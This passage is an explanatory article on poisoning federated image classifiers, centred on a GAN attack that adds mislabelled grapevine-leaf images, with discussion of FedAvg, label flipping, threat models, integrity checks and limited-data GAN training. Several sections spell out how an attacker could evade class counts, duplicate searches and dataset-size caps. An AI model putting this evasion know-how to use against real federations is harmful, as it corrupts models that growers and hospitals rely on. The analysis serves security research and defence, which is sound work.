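# Data Poisoning of Federated Learning with GAN-Generated Images

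## Federated learning, data poisoning and generative adversarial networks

Federated learning trains a single machine learning model on data that stay with their owners. Each client, such as a phone, a hospital or a farm, trains a copy of the model on its own records and sends the result to a central server, which merges the copies into one. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google named the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). They were thinking of phones, which hold private data and have slow uploads.

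In federated learning, the server cannot inspect the data that clients train on. An attacker who controls some of the clients can exploit this by corrupting their training data, which is called data poisoning. The server then averages the resulting updates into the model that everyone uses. The attacker can mislabel images that the clients already hold, or create new ones with a generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of neural networks that together learn to produce images resembling a given set.

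### One round of training

The server holds the global model, which is in effect a long list of numbers, the network's parameters $w$. At the start of a round it picks a random fraction of the clients and sends them the current parameters. Each chosen client then runs stochastic gradient descent on its own data. It takes a small batch of examples, computes how the error on them changes with each parameter, moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the error, and goes on to the next batch, for a fixed number of passes through the data. It returns the resulting parameters to the server as its update. The server averages the updates, giving each client a weight proportional to its number of training examples, and the average is the global model for the next round. McMahan and colleagues named this rule federated averaging, or FedAvg:

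$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^{k}$$

Here $w_{t+1}^{k}$ stands for the parameters that client $k$ returns, $n_k$ for the number of examples it trained on, and $n$ for the total number of examples across the clients in the sum.

Suppose five clients train on 600 images each, and for one parameter four of them return 0.50 and the fifth returns 1.00. Each client has a weight of one fifth, so the new global value is 0.60, and the fifth client has shifted the mean by a fifth of its deviation from the others. If that client had trained on 1,200 images, its weight would be 1,200/3,600, or one third, and the mean would be about 0.67. In a round with 100 clients of equal size, the same deviation would shift the mean by only 0.005. An attacker's influence therefore depends on how many clients the attacker controls, how much data those clients count for, and how far their updates lie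 from the rest.

FedAvg does not check for any of this. McMahan and colleagues listed clients that send corrupted updates among the practical problems they did not address. FedAvg is still the most widely used aggregation rule, according to *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues, 2025), a survey of more than 200 papers.

Training also depends on how the data are spread over the clients. Shuffling all the training examples and dealing them out at random gives every client data from the same distribution, so the expected error on one client's share equals the error on the whole. Such data are called independent and identically distributed (IID). Real clients rarely have IID data, since one person photographs dogs and another photographs receipts. McMahan and colleagues built an extreme non-IID case from MNIST, a collection of handwritten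 digits. They sorted the images by digit, cut them into 200 blocks of 300, and gave each of 100 clients two blocks, so most clients held only two different digits. With the same training settings, a small convolutional network (a standard type of image classifier) needed 20 rounds to reach 99% accuracy on the IID split and 229 on the sorted one. Non-IID data do not always slow training, though. With lines from Shakespeare's plays and one client per speaking role, training took 41 rounds on the natural split and 192 on the shuffled one, perhaps because a few roles have a great many lines.

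Non-IID data probably make poisoning a greater threat. Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues argue that an attacker can exploit skewed local updates, and that skew also weakens aggregation rules designed to discard outliers. When clean clients' updates already differ widely, another unusual update is harder to notice. The label-flipping and grapevine experiments below both use roughly IID data, so they do not test this harder case.

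### Poisoning the data and poisoning the model

*GAN-Driven Data Poisoning Attacks and Their Mitigation in Federated Learning Systems* (Psychogyios, Velivassaki and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two ways a compromised client can do harm. In data poisoning, the attacker alters the training data, and the client's ordinary software then trains on it. In model poisoning, the attacker alters the model's parameters before they go to the server.

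Model poisoning gives an attacker far more freedom than data poisoning. The attacker can multiply an update by ten, or solve an optimisation problem to find the most damaging one. *Partner in Crime* (2024), a paper on strengthening targeted attacks, cites work in which Fang and colleagues craft updates to push the global model in the opposite direction to the one it would have taken without the attack. A data poisoner cannot set the update directly, because it has to come from normal training on some set of examples. However, Tolpegin, Truex and colleagues (2020) point out in *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems* that mislabelling data requires no knowledge of the network's architecture or loss function and no tampering with the client's software, so a non-expert could do it.

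Some attacks both poison the training data and alter the model updates. PoisonGAN, an earlier attack by Zhang and colleagues, trains on generated images with false labels and then, as Psychogyios and colleagues describe it, scales up the resulting updates before sending them. Any damage comes from the images and the scaling together, so it is hard to use PoisonGAN to test what poisoned data can do alone.

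Attacks also differ in their aim. A targeted attack makes the global model misclassify one chosen class (the source) as another (the target). A model degradation attack, which many papers call "untargeted", lowers accuracy across all classes. In a vineyard, a targeted attack might make the classifier label diseased leaves as healthy, so that the grower does not spray, but leave it working normally for everything else. Tolpegin and colleagues consider this selectivity an advantage for the attacker, since a model that fails everywhere is easy to spot. Backdoor attacks are related, but they make the model err only when an image contains a special trigger pattern, which the attacks on grapevine images do not need.

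### Label flipping

Label flipping, the simplest form of data poisoning, changes the class labels of training images but not the images themselves. Researchers had studied it for years on centrally trained models before Tolpegin and colleagues, among others, applied it to federated learning. In their attack, every compromised client relabels all its images of the source class as the target class.

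The researchers tested the rule on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes such as dog, cat and airplane, and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale pictures of ten kinds of clothing. They divided the training data randomly among 50 clients. In each of 200 rounds, the server drew five clients, took a plain average and applied no defence. The researchers varied the share of compromised clients from 2% to 50% and averaged most results over ten runs. Their main measure was source class recall, the percentage of test images from the source class that the model classifies correctly. The table gives the loss in recall, in percentage points, for three of the six class pairs they tested.

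| Compromised clients | Dog → cat | Trouser → dress | Shirt → T-shirt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0 | 0.12 | −1 |
| 4% | 3.21 | 0.42 | 2.19 |
| 10% | 7.92 | 2.27 | 7.34 |
| 20% | 25.4 | 2.41 | 9.81 |
| 30% | 49.5 | 40.3 | 19.9 |
| 40% | 69.2 | 45.4 | 39 |
| 50% | 69.2 | 42 | 43.4 |

At 40%, the model no longer recognised any dogs, but overall accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell only from 78.3% to 74.4%, a drop that an operator watching only that number could easily attribute to chance. Each class makes up a tenth of the test set, so losing one class completely lowers accuracy by a few points at most, and the model presumably recovered some of those points by getting more cats right. In the experiment that measured the effect on other classes, source recall fell by 6 to 10 points for five of the six pairs, while the recall of all classes outside the pair changed by no more than 0.34 points.

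When only a small share of clients is compromised, the evidence is weaker than later summaries suggest. *A Survey on Vulnerability of Federated Learning* (2023) reports that 4% of clients sufficed to cut recall by 10 points on Fashion-MNIST. Tolpegin and colleagues write "~10%" in their text, but their table gives a loss of 7.16 points for the class pair in question (coat to shirt) and losses of 0.42 and 2.19 points for the other two clothing pairs. The experimental design explains some of this unevenness. If five of 50 clients (10%) are compromised and the server draws five clients at random each round, about 58% of rounds include no compromised clients. The final model then depends a good deal on which clients took part in the last few rounds.

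The attack worked better on a pair of classes that the model rarely confused than on one that it often confused. A model trained without poisoning mistook dogs for cats 200 times and airplanes for birds 16 times, but with 10% of clients compromised, airplane recall fell by 10.2 points and dog recall by 7.92. Tolpegin and colleagues conclude that an attacker may find it hard to pick the most vulnerable pair. *A Survey on Vulnerability of Federated Learning* describes another attack based on the opposite idea, that flipping works better between classes that are close together in the network's feature space. Both claims could hold, because counts of past mistakes and distances in feature space are different measures, but six pairs are too few to settle much.

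Plain label flipping can only use images the attacker already has. With 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images split over 50 clients, each client holds about 1,000, of which roughly 100 show dogs, and the attacker can flip only those 100. The attacker must also overwrite stored labels, which may be noticed or may not be possible. With an image generator, the attacker can instead add new mislabeled images and leave the stored labels unchanged.

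### Generative adversarial networks

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, proposed training two networks against each other. The generator $G$ turns a vector of random numbers $z$ into an image $G(z)$. The discriminator $D$ takes an image $x$ and outputs a number between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that the image came from the training data and not from the generator. They compare the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police: as each side improves, the other has to improve as well, until nobody can tell the forgeries from real money. Formally, the two networks play a game over one quantity:

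$$\min_G \max_D V(D,G) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{data}}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p_z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

The first term is high when the discriminator gives real images a probability near 1, and the second is high when it gives generated images a probability near 0. Training adjusts $D$ to raise $V$ and $G$ to lower it. Suppose $D$ assigns 0.9 to every real image and 0.1 to every generated one. Then $V = \log 0.9 + \log 0.9 \approx -0.21$, a good result for the discriminator. If the generated images become so realistic that $D$ can do no better than assign 0.5 to every image, $V$ falls to $-\log 4 \approx -1.39$. Goodfellow and colleagues prove that this is the lowest value the generator can reach against the best possible discriminator, and that the generator reaches it only when generated images follow exactly the same distribution as real ones.

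The proof assumes networks of unlimited capacity. In practice, training alternates between updating the discriminator on a batch of real and generated images and updating the generator. Training can stall early on because $D$ rejects the generator's crude output with near certainty, and $\log(1 - D(G(z)))$ then barely responds to small changes in $G$. The usual remedy, also from the 2014 paper, is to train $G$ to maximise $\log D(G(z))$ instead, which gives a much stronger gradient at that stage. The *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) on GANs notes that the zero-sum version is of interest mostly because it is easy to analyse.

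The generator never receives a real image as input. It learns about the data only through the discriminator's responses, which is why PoisonGAN can use the global model as the discriminator.

The best-known failure of GAN training is mode collapse. If the current discriminator classifies a particular image as real, the generator can lower its loss by mapping many values of $z$ to that image. The samples may each look convincing, but they repeat a few prototypes and lose the variety of the real data. Goodfellow and colleagues warned of this problem, which they called "the Helvetica scenario", and attributed it to training the generator too long without updating the discriminator. A thousand images from a collapsed generator are therefore much less useful to a poisoner than a thousand varied ones.

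A standard GAN also gives no control over what it produces. After training on ten classes, it outputs an image from any of them, with no label attached. Mirza and Osindero (2014), in *Conditional Generative Adversarial Nets*, fixed this by feeding the class label $y$ to both networks:

$$\min_G \max_D V(D,G) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{data}}}[\log D(x|y)] + \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p_z}[\log(1 - D(G(z|y)))]$$

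The discriminator now judges whether an image is plausible for the stated class, so the generator has to match the label too. *Generative Adversarial Networks and Adversarial Autoencoders* (2021) explains that the label is a vector with a 1 in the position of the class and 0 elsewhere, which the programmer appends to the generator's noise and to the discriminator's image. After training, the user picks a class and gets an image of it. Mirza and Osindero showed this on handwritten digits and offered it as a proof of concept, since their model scored below the unconditional one. A poisoner who wants images of a single class can also train an ordinary GAN on that class alone, but this leaves fewer images to train on.

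GANs are no longer the leading way to generate images. According to *Image Generation Models* (Shirvani, 2026), a technical history of the field, diffusion models further improved the state of the art and are the foundation of many current text-to-image systems. These models generate an image by removing noise step by step.

To judge how close generated images come to real ones, researchers mostly quote the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID, from Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*. The computation passes both sets of images through Inception-v3, a network already trained to recognise objects, and records the activations of a late layer, which serve as a numerical description of each picture. It then treats each set of descriptions as a bell-shaped (Gaussian) cloud with a mean and a covariance, $m$ and $C$ for the generated images and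 $m_w$ and $C_w$ for the real ones, and measures the distance between the clouds:

$$\text{FID} = \lVert m - m_w \rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\!\left(C + C_w - 2\,(C C_w)^{1/2}\right)$$

The first part grows when the two sets differ on average, and the second grows when they differ in spread. A collapsed generator therefore scores badly even if each of its images looks fine. With a single feature, if the real set has mean 0 and variance 1 and the generated set has mean 3 and variance 4, the score is $9 + (1 + 4 - 4) = 10$, compared with 0 for identical sets.

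Heusel and colleagues added noise, blur, black rectangles and other damage to photographs of faces and found that FID rose steadily with the damage. But a given score does not mean the same thing on every dataset. The same type of GAN, trained the same way, reached 12.5 on faces and 57.5 on bedrooms. Heusel and colleagues also generated 50,000 images for each measurement, far more than many small studies have available for comparison. And since FID ignores labels, a good score does not establish that a generated leaf shows the intended disease.

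Psychogyios and colleagues use a GAN to poison the training data of a federated classifier of grapevine leaf disease. The attacker controls up to 30% of the clients and trains the GAN on their leaf images. The generated images are given wrong labels, either "healthy" for leaf blight in the targeted version or random classes in the model degradation version. The attacker adds them to the clients' training data and leaves the original images and labels unchanged. The compromised clients then train and send their model updates as usual, and the false labels affect the global model when the server averages the updates.

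## What the attacker controls and why no stored image has to change

In the grapevine study by Psychogyios and colleagues, a single adversary has broken into all the compromised clients (up to 30% of the total) before training starts and can pool their images. The adversary can add to the training data but cannot edit the images or labels already there, change the training code, or read or alter the local model's parameters. The adversary also doesn't know how the server combines the updates or what data the other clients hold.

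The adversary needs examples of every class. In the experiment, each client holds images of all four classes (black measles, black rot, leaf blight and healthy leaves) in about the same proportions as the whole dataset, so the adversary's pooled images are a smaller sample with a similar mix. Thirty per cent of the clients would hold about 1,400 of the dataset's 4,639 grapevine images, including about 320 of leaf blight, before setting any aside for testing. The paper gives the number of clients only as "X" and does not report how many generated images the adversary added.

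Psychogyios and colleagues loosely limit how many generated images a compromised client can add. Its real and generated images together must not exceed a clean client's total "by a large margin", because training has to take about the same time on both clients. If every client makes the same number of passes over its data, a client that doubles its images takes twice as long and may stand out. The paper does not specify how large a margin is too large.

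### Altering, adding and replacing

Suppose client $k$ holds $n_k$ original images and the attacker adds $m_k$ mislabelled ones. The client's software then trains to lower

$$F'_k(w) = \frac{n_k}{n_k+m_k}\,F_k(w) + \frac{m_k}{n_k+m_k}\,P_k(w)$$

where $F_k$ is the average error on the originals and $P_k$ the average error on the added images, measured against their false labels. So the claim that the attack leaves local data unmodified is true in a narrow sense. Every original file and label survives, but the training set is different, and so is the update.

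Training on the originals helps the attacker hide, because it keeps the poisoned update closer to the clean ones, but it also weakens the attack. Ordinary label flipping on 30% of the clients would turn 30% of the federation's leaf blight images into "healthy" ones. If the same clients instead add one mislabelled image for each leaf blight original, the share of leaf blight images with false labels is 0.3/1.3, or 23%. The clients would have to add about 1.4 images per original to reach 30%, and more than 3.3 for false labels to outnumber true ones. Because leaf blight makes up 23% of the dataset, adding 3.3 images per original would lengthen training on each compromised client by about 77%, which is hard to reconcile with the limit on training time. This arithmetic treats the federation as one pooled dataset, so it only approximates the effect of averaging separately trained models.

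Some evidence suggests that these proportions matter. In *Federated Art Chase*, Perifanis and Pavlidis (2026) trained ten clients to recognise sketches and found that label flipping became effective only when the attacker relabelled most of the source class. But their clients adjusted only the last layer of a network that was already 97.5% accurate, and such a model is probably harder to mislead than one that learns from scratch. *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (2026), a review of federated learning, lists the grapevine attack among methods that work even with limited data, but also cites a finding that aggregation can dilute wrong labels until they have little effect.

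An attacker with more access can avoid the dilution by discarding the original images. *A GAN-Based Data Poisoning Attack Against Federated Learning Systems and Its Countermeasure* (Sun, Gao and colleagues, 2024) describes such an attack using VagueGAN, a generator that makes deliberately noisy images. The compromised client replaces its whole dataset with VagueGAN's output, so the term with $F_k$ disappears. The attacker has every privilege on the client, including control of the training process. Sun and colleagues also describe the earlier PoisonGAN as a way to enlarge local datasets, which suggests that adding images was not new in 2023. Psychogyios and colleagues contributed the rule that the attacker may only add images to the data.

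### Where an attacker can add but not edit

Psychogyios and colleagues defend the rule by arguing that a client may protect its dataset, that tampering with the dataset could expose the attacker, and that the attacker may control only part of the client's system. They do not name a real system that works this way.

The best candidates for this attack are clients that gather data from many people. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021), a critique of poisoning research, describes federations in which each client is a bank or hospital that trains on its customers' or patients' records. A customer can create new records but cannot edit anyone else's. A wine cooperative whose members upload leaf photographs would be similar. Write-once archives and append-only databases also let staff add records but not change existing ones.

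However, the grapevine attacker reads all the images on every compromised client, while an ordinary contributor to such a system can rarely read everyone else's images. A stolen staff account with permission to view and upload might be enough. An attacker could also train the GAN on images from elsewhere. The grapevine photographs come from PlantVillage, a public collection, so an attacker could get them without breaking into a client. Psychogyios and colleagues leave open, for future work, whether a GAN trained on one vineyard's leaves can poison a model for another.

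The rule makes less sense for a device that the attacker fully controls. Someone with administrator rights on a phone or a farm computer can change the labels, or ignore the data and edit the update directly. Adding images also works only if the training software automatically loads new files. If it reads from a fixed list of approved files, it won't train on the generated leaf images.

### What an integrity check would notice

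Exposure is the weakest of the three reasons, because added files also leave traces. The table shows which common checks would catch each kind of tampering. A hash is a short value computed from a record's contents, here including its label, and it changes if anything in the record changes.

| Check | Labels altered | Generated images added | Dataset replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash of each original record | Yes | No | Yes |
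| Hash of the complete training set | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Number of images | No | Yes | Only if the total changes |
| Share of each class | Usually | Yes if all are "healthy", barely if labels are random | Only if the shares change |
| Search for exact duplicates | No | No | No |
| Expert review of images and labels | Yes | Yes | Probably, if the images look poor |

Added images therefore pass a check that old records are intact, though a check for new records can detect them. The targeted attack is fairly easy to notice by counting the images in each class. A client with a tenth of the grapevine data holds about 100 images of healthy leaves and 108 of leaves with leaf blight. Adding one image mislabelled as healthy for each leaf blight original would double the healthy class and raise its share of the client's data from 22% to 36%.

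Finding someone to do the counting is difficult. The server cannot see the data, and Shejwalkar and colleagues point out that inspection is impossible when the clients are people's own phones. Banks and hospitals can inspect what their users submit, and could remove mislabelled records. But any such check has to run on the compromised client, where the attacker may be able to interfere.

A server that weights updates by dataset size receives the number of examples each client trained on. Shejwalkar and colleagues recommend capping that number, and found a cap highly effective against attacks that lower overall accuracy. They were defending against clients with up to 100 times the normal amount of data, and a grapevine attacker who stays close to the normal amount would fall under the cap. The number would not jump during training either, because the images are in place before the first round.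 Weighting by size would also give the attacker more influence. If three of ten equal clients enlarge their datasets by half, their combined weight rises from 30% to 39%. Psychogyios and colleagues describe their aggregation as simple averaging, so the attackers in their experiment may not have gained this extra weight.

Federated learning software offers little protection by default. *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 platforms from companies and universities and found no stated security guarantee for 11 of them. The other three, from IBM, Alibaba and the Flower project, offer robust aggregation rules such as Krum, which examine the updates but not the data used to produce them.

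### Whether the attack needs a generator

An attacker who can add generated images can presumably add real ones. In the simplest version of this attack, the attacker copies each leaf blight image and labels the copy "healthy". The client then has the same image under two labels, and the error on that image is lowest when the model gives each label a probability of one half. With two copies per original, the error is lowest when the model gives "healthy" a probability of two thirds.

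Copies have a clear advantage over generated images because they look exactly like real leaves. If a GAN leaves visible flaws in its output, a classifier can learn to label flawed leaves as healthy and still label real leaf blight correctly. The targeted attack did make the global model misclassify many real leaves, so the classifier cannot have completely separated generated leaves from real ones, but the flaws may have weakened the attack.

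A duplicate search finds exact copies immediately, but an attacker can avoid this by flipping or slightly rotating each copy, or by exchanging images between compromised clients. If three of ten clients are compromised, each could receive about 215 real leaf blight images from the other two, or two for each one it already has, without duplicating any of its own. This is more than the 1.4 additions per original needed to match ordinary label flipping, and it requires no generator.

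Shejwalkar and colleagues built a large-scale attack of this kind. They pooled the data of all compromised clients, flipped the labels, and made as many new examples as they wanted by adding random noise to existing ones. Using more mislabelled data produced larger updates with higher error, which did more damage under plain averaging. They did not compare the noisy copies with GAN images, but the attack evidently did not need a generator to do damage.

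A GAN could still sometimes be useful, because it can supply more variety than a few repeated photographs, so that the model learns a wrong rule about leaf blight in general instead of memorising particular pictures. Its output also does not match any stored file, even in a search across all the clients. But a GAN trained on 320 leaves contains no information about leaf blight beyond those 320 leaves, and ordinary flips, rotations and crops provide variety with very little computation. Psychogyios and colleagues did not test mislabelled real images under the same conditions, so their experiment cannot show how much of the damage came from the generator and how much from the wrong labels.

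### How many clients an attacker could control

Psychogyios and colleagues chose 30% because comparable studies of attacks and defences used similar figures. They say the attack succeeds with a limited number of compromised clients, but they report results only for 30%.

Shejwalkar and colleagues, from the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Google, consider such figures unrealistic for large systems. Google's Gboard keyboard has about a billion installations, so 30% would mean 300 million phones. They put the practical limit at about 0.1% of clients for data poisoning and 0.01% for model poisoning, which requires breaking into the device. Even 0.01% of Gboard's users is 100,000 phones, which would cost $2.5 million at their estimate of $25 per device. The attacker would then have to evade malware detection and keep up with frequent changes to the training software. Anyone able to do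 all that could make money more directly through bank fraud or ransomware. They argue that an insider at the company is a more plausible way to reach a double-digit share, but an insider could probably take over the server as well.

They tested data poisoning with 0.1% of clients compromised and plain averaging, on thousands of simulated clients with non-IID data. Accuracy fell from 86.6% to 85.1% on CIFAR-10 and from 85.4% to 85.3% on a set of shopping records. For handwritten characters, the paper reports a loss of 2 points in its introduction but about 5 in its results. Much of this robustness comes from random client selection. When the server draws 50 clients from 34,000 and 0.1% are compromised, about 95% of rounds include no compromised client. The smallest compromised share in the label-flipping experiments by Tolpegin and colleagues was 2%, which is 20 times the 0.1% limit.

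These results cover only attacks on overall accuracy, so they apply only to the version of the grapevine attack that degrades the model. Shejwalkar and colleagues did not test targeted attacks, but they note in an appendix that simple label flipping can plant a backdoor even in systems with strong defences.

The 0.1% limit also cannot apply to a federation of ten vineyards, where a single compromised client is already 10%. Small federations usually include every client in every round, so random selection does not protect them. Shejwalkar and colleagues tested federations of 50 institutions and found that data poisoning had no effect, but they compromised only a small percentage of the institutions' users, a much weaker attack than compromising 15 of the 50 institutions themselves. They consider attacks on the institutions themselves unlikely because banks and hospitals have contracts with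 each other and professionally maintained software. Vineyards may have neither, and if they all buy the same monitoring system, one security flaw could expose many of them.

Researchers still disagree about what share of clients to assume is compromised. *XFED* (2026), a paper on model poisoning, argues that malware, widespread application flaws or a compromised software update could reach a significant number of clients. This makes a large share more believable, but it fits poorly with the grapevine attacker's other limits. Someone who controls a software update can rewrite the training code as well as add images. The compromised clients in *XFED* also work without communicating, so they could not pool their data to train a GAN.

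Chen and colleagues mostly side with Shejwalkar and colleagues and recommend testing with 1% to 10% of clients compromised and clients selected at random. They calculate that if the server picks 10 of 100 clients each round, an attacker must compromise 71 to be 99% certain of controlling at least four of the ten. This standard is demanding, since a data poisoner can do damage without being nearly certain of controlling 40% of the clients in every round. In their experiments, backdoor attacks that had looked uniformly strong under ideal conditions became unstable under realistic ones, and their results varied by dataset. Several still worked well on CIFAR-10 and on text. Chen and colleagues have not yet published their results for attacks on overall accuracy, including label flipping.

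The share of clients that are compromised may also be the wrong thing to measure. When Perifanis and Pavlidis planted a backdoor through 30%, 50% and 100% of their ten clients, it succeeded on 21.9%, 31.3% and 54.7% of attempts. They concluded that the amount of poisoned data reaching the average explained the backdoor's strength better than the share of attackers. In the grapevine experiment, that amount depends on how many images each compromised client added, which Psychogyios and colleagues do not report.

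## Training the generator on a few hundred images

The grapevine photographs come from PlantVillage, which has 61,486 leaf images in 39 classes. Psychogyios and colleagues used the four grapevine classes, which contain 1,383 images of black measles (Esca), 1,180 of black rot, 1,076 of leaf blight and 1,000 of healthy leaves. They shrank each image from 256 × 256 pixels to 128 × 128. The GAN for the targeted attack trains only on the attacker's leaf blight images, which number at most about 323. The GAN for the model degradation attack trains on all of the attacker's roughly 1,400 images.

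Both training sets are tiny for a GAN. The grapevine generator closely follows DCGAN. Radford, Metz and Chintala introduced that design in *Unsupervised Representation Learning with Deep Convolutional Generative Adversarial Networks* (2015) and trained it on about 3 million photographs of bedrooms and, separately, on 350,000 faces.

### Why a GAN fails on so few images

The discriminator is supposed to learn what real images have in common. If it is trained on only a few hundred, it can memorise them instead and reject all other images, however realistic. Its outputs then don't help the generator improve.

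*Differentiable Augmentation for Data-Efficient GAN Training* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2020) reports this for BigGAN, a large GAN, trained on a tenth of CIFAR-10, or 5,000 images. The discriminator soon classified nearly 100% of its training images correctly, but its accuracy on images it had not seen fell below 30%. The best FID (lower is better) was 39.8, compared with 9.6 for the full dataset.

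Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2020), in *Training Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data*, trained another GAN, StyleGAN2, on subsets of 70,000 face images. In every run, FID improved at first and then worsened, and it worsened sooner when there were fewer images. By then the discriminator was responding to only a handful of features, so the generator could produce nonsense in every other respect. Without augmentation, image quality and variety were generally poor below 30,000 training images, almost a hundred times as many as the grapevine attacker has for leaf blight.

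Shrinking the network to limit memorisation has had mixed results. Zhao and colleagues cut BigGAN to a quarter of its width and improved its FID on the 5,000 images from 39.8 to 29.0. Karras and colleagues shrank only StyleGAN2's discriminator and found that this generally made the results worse and did not prevent overfitting.

### Augmenting what the discriminator sees

People who train image classifiers usually deal with overfitting by augmentation, which means showing the network randomly flipped, rotated or recoloured versions of each image. In a GAN this can backfire, because the generator may learn to produce the distortions too. Zhao and colleagues tried several ways of applying random colour changes, shifts and blanked-out squares on the full CIFAR-10 dataset:

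| Images that receive the random changes | FID |
|---|---|
| None | 9.59 |
| Real images only | 49.38 |
| Real and generated images, but only while the discriminator trains | 126.96 |
| Real and generated images, while either network trains | 8.59 |

When Zhao and colleagues altered only the real images, the generator copied the blank squares and odd colours. When they altered images only while training the discriminator, it became over 90% accurate on altered images but less than 10% accurate on unaltered generated ones. The generator was training on the discriminator's responses to the unaltered images, so it could fool the discriminator without improving. The last method, named DiffAugment, avoids both problems. The changes must be differentiable so that the error signal can pass back through them to the generator.

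Karras and colleagues independently developed the same method and worked out when the distortions leak into the generated images. If every face is rotated at random by 0°, 90°, 180° or 270°, all four orientations become equally common whether the faces started upright or sideways, so the generator picks an orientation arbitrarily. If some faces are left unrotated, upright faces remain more common, and the generator can match the real data only by producing upright faces. In their tests, leaks were unlikely as long as each distortion was applied with a probability below 0.8.

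Their method, adaptive discriminator augmentation (ADA), adjusts this probability $p$ during training. It tracks

$$r_t = \mathbb{E}[\operatorname{sign}(D_{\text{train}})]$$

where $D_{\text{train}}$ is the discriminator's raw score for a training image, positive for "real" and negative for "generated". A value of 0 indicates no overfitting, and a value of 1 means that the discriminator recognises every training image as real. ADA raises $p$ when $r_t$ exceeds 0.6, the point at which 80% of training images get a positive score, and lowers it otherwise.

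Most later methods still focus on the discriminator. *Deceive D* (2021) presents some generated images to it as real, to keep it from becoming too confident. *StudioGAN* (2022), a benchmark of GANs, describes LeCam regularisation, which changes the training objective to one that should work better with little data. *A Survey on Generative Modeling with Limited Data* (2023) describes ANDA, which distorts real images and presents them to the discriminator as fakes, to discourage the generator from producing similar distortions.

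*Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* (2025), a survey and benchmark, credits ADA with eliminating overfitting even on small datasets. Karras and colleagues also report this, but when they trained on 2,000 faces, $p$ rose above the safe limit, and FID began to worsen once $p$ passed about 0.5. The grapevine attacker has less than a sixth as many leaf blight images.

*Reducing Training Sample Memorization in GANs by Training with Memorization Rejection* (2022) found that augmentation with DiffAugment does not stop a generator from reproducing its training images. Near-copies of leaf blight photographs can still serve as poison, but a GAN that produces nothing else has little advantage over flipping or rotating the originals. Psychogyios and colleagues do not report comparing their generated leaves with the closest training images.

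### The grapevine generator

The generator starts from a vector of 100 random numbers and turns it into a 4 × 4 grid with 256 values at each position. The grid then passes through a series of transposed convolutions. Each one uses learned weights to spread every value over a patch of a larger grid, doubling the width and height, so the grid grows from 4 to 8, 16, 32, 64 and then 128 pixels across. The original DCGAN stopped at 64. The last layer produces three colour values for each pixel, and the tanh function keeps them between −1 and 1, the same range as the rescaled photographs.

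Batch normalisation between layers rescales the values to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Radford and colleagues found this critical for deep generators, which often collapsed to producing a single image without it. The discriminator mirrors the generator, reducing a 128 × 128 image step by step to one score.

Before an image reaches the discriminator, an extra layer randomly flips, rotates, zooms and shifts it. These changes are a sensible selection, because when Karras and colleagues trained on 2,000 faces, flips, rotations, shifts and other geometric changes provided most of the benefit, while added noise and blanked-out squares did little. Psychogyios and colleagues don't specify whether the layer is also active while the generator trains, which made the difference between an FID of 127 and one of 8.6 in the CIFAR-10 comparison. It probably is, since it sits in front of the discriminator.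 They also don't give the probability of each change, so the generator may reproduce some of the distortions. That would do little harm to this attack, because a rotated leaf still shows leaf blight.

The learning rate, which controls the size of each training step, was 0.001. Radford and colleagues had tried this value for DCGAN, found it too high and used 0.0002 instead. The higher rate may suit the leaf images better than it suited theirs, but Psychogyios and colleagues do not report trying other values.

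### Two loss functions and one penalty

It is unclear what the grapevine GAN trained to minimise. Psychogyios and colleagues write that both networks use binary cross-entropy, the standard GAN loss, which trains the discriminator to classify images as real or generated. They then write that they use the Wasserstein distance, also known as the earth mover's distance:

$$W(P_r, P_\theta) = \inf_{\gamma \in \Pi(P_r, P_\theta)} \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim \gamma}\big[\lVert x - y \rVert\big]$$

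Here $P_r$ is the distribution of real images and $P_\theta$ is the distribution of generated images. If each is a pile of earth, $\gamma$ is a plan for reshaping one pile into the other, $\Pi$ is the set of all such plans, and $\lVert x-y \rVert$ is the distance a bit of earth travels. The infimum ($\inf$) gives the smallest average distance over all plans.

This distance has an advantage over the original GAN objective when real and generated images do not overlap. Suppose all the real data lie at 0 on a line and all the generated data at 5. The distance is 5, and it falls to 2 if the generated data move to 2. A perfect discriminator separates the two sets completely in both cases, so the original objective stays at 0 and does not improve for the generator as its data move closer.

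Nobody can search through every plan for a set of images, so *Wasserstein GAN* (2017) trains a network to approximate the distance. The network learns to score real images as far above generated ones as possible, with a limit on how steeply the score may change from one image to another. The paper enforced this limit by keeping every weight within a small range, which it called "a clearly terrible way" to do so. *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs* (2017) explains that this network is called a critic because it is not trained to classify. Binary cross-entropy trains a network to classify, so the two descriptions of the grapevine GAN conflict.

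The GAN most likely used binary cross-entropy with a penalty called DRAGAN, and the Wasserstein distance was probably only part of the motivation. *On Convergence and Stability of GANs* (Kodali, Abernethy and colleagues, 2017) introduced DRAGAN and used it mainly with the ordinary GAN loss. The penalty limits the discriminator's steepness only near real images, whereas a Wasserstein critic needs the limit everywhere. Anyone reproducing the grapevine generator would still have to guess which loss it used.

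Kodali and colleagues had noticed that when a GAN collapses to a few repeated images, the discriminator's output often changes very sharply around some real images. A sharp peak of this kind encourages the generator to map many different noise vectors to one picture. DRAGAN adds a term to the discriminator's loss that discourages such peaks:

$$\lambda \cdot \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P_{\text{real}},\; \delta \sim N_d(0,\,cI)}\Big[\big(\lVert \nabla_x D_\theta(x+\delta) \rVert - k\big)^2\Big]$$

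- $x$ is a real image, and $\delta$ is random noise drawn from a bell-shaped distribution with variance $c$. It has one number for each of the image's $d$ colour values, of which a 128 × 128 leaf has 49,152.
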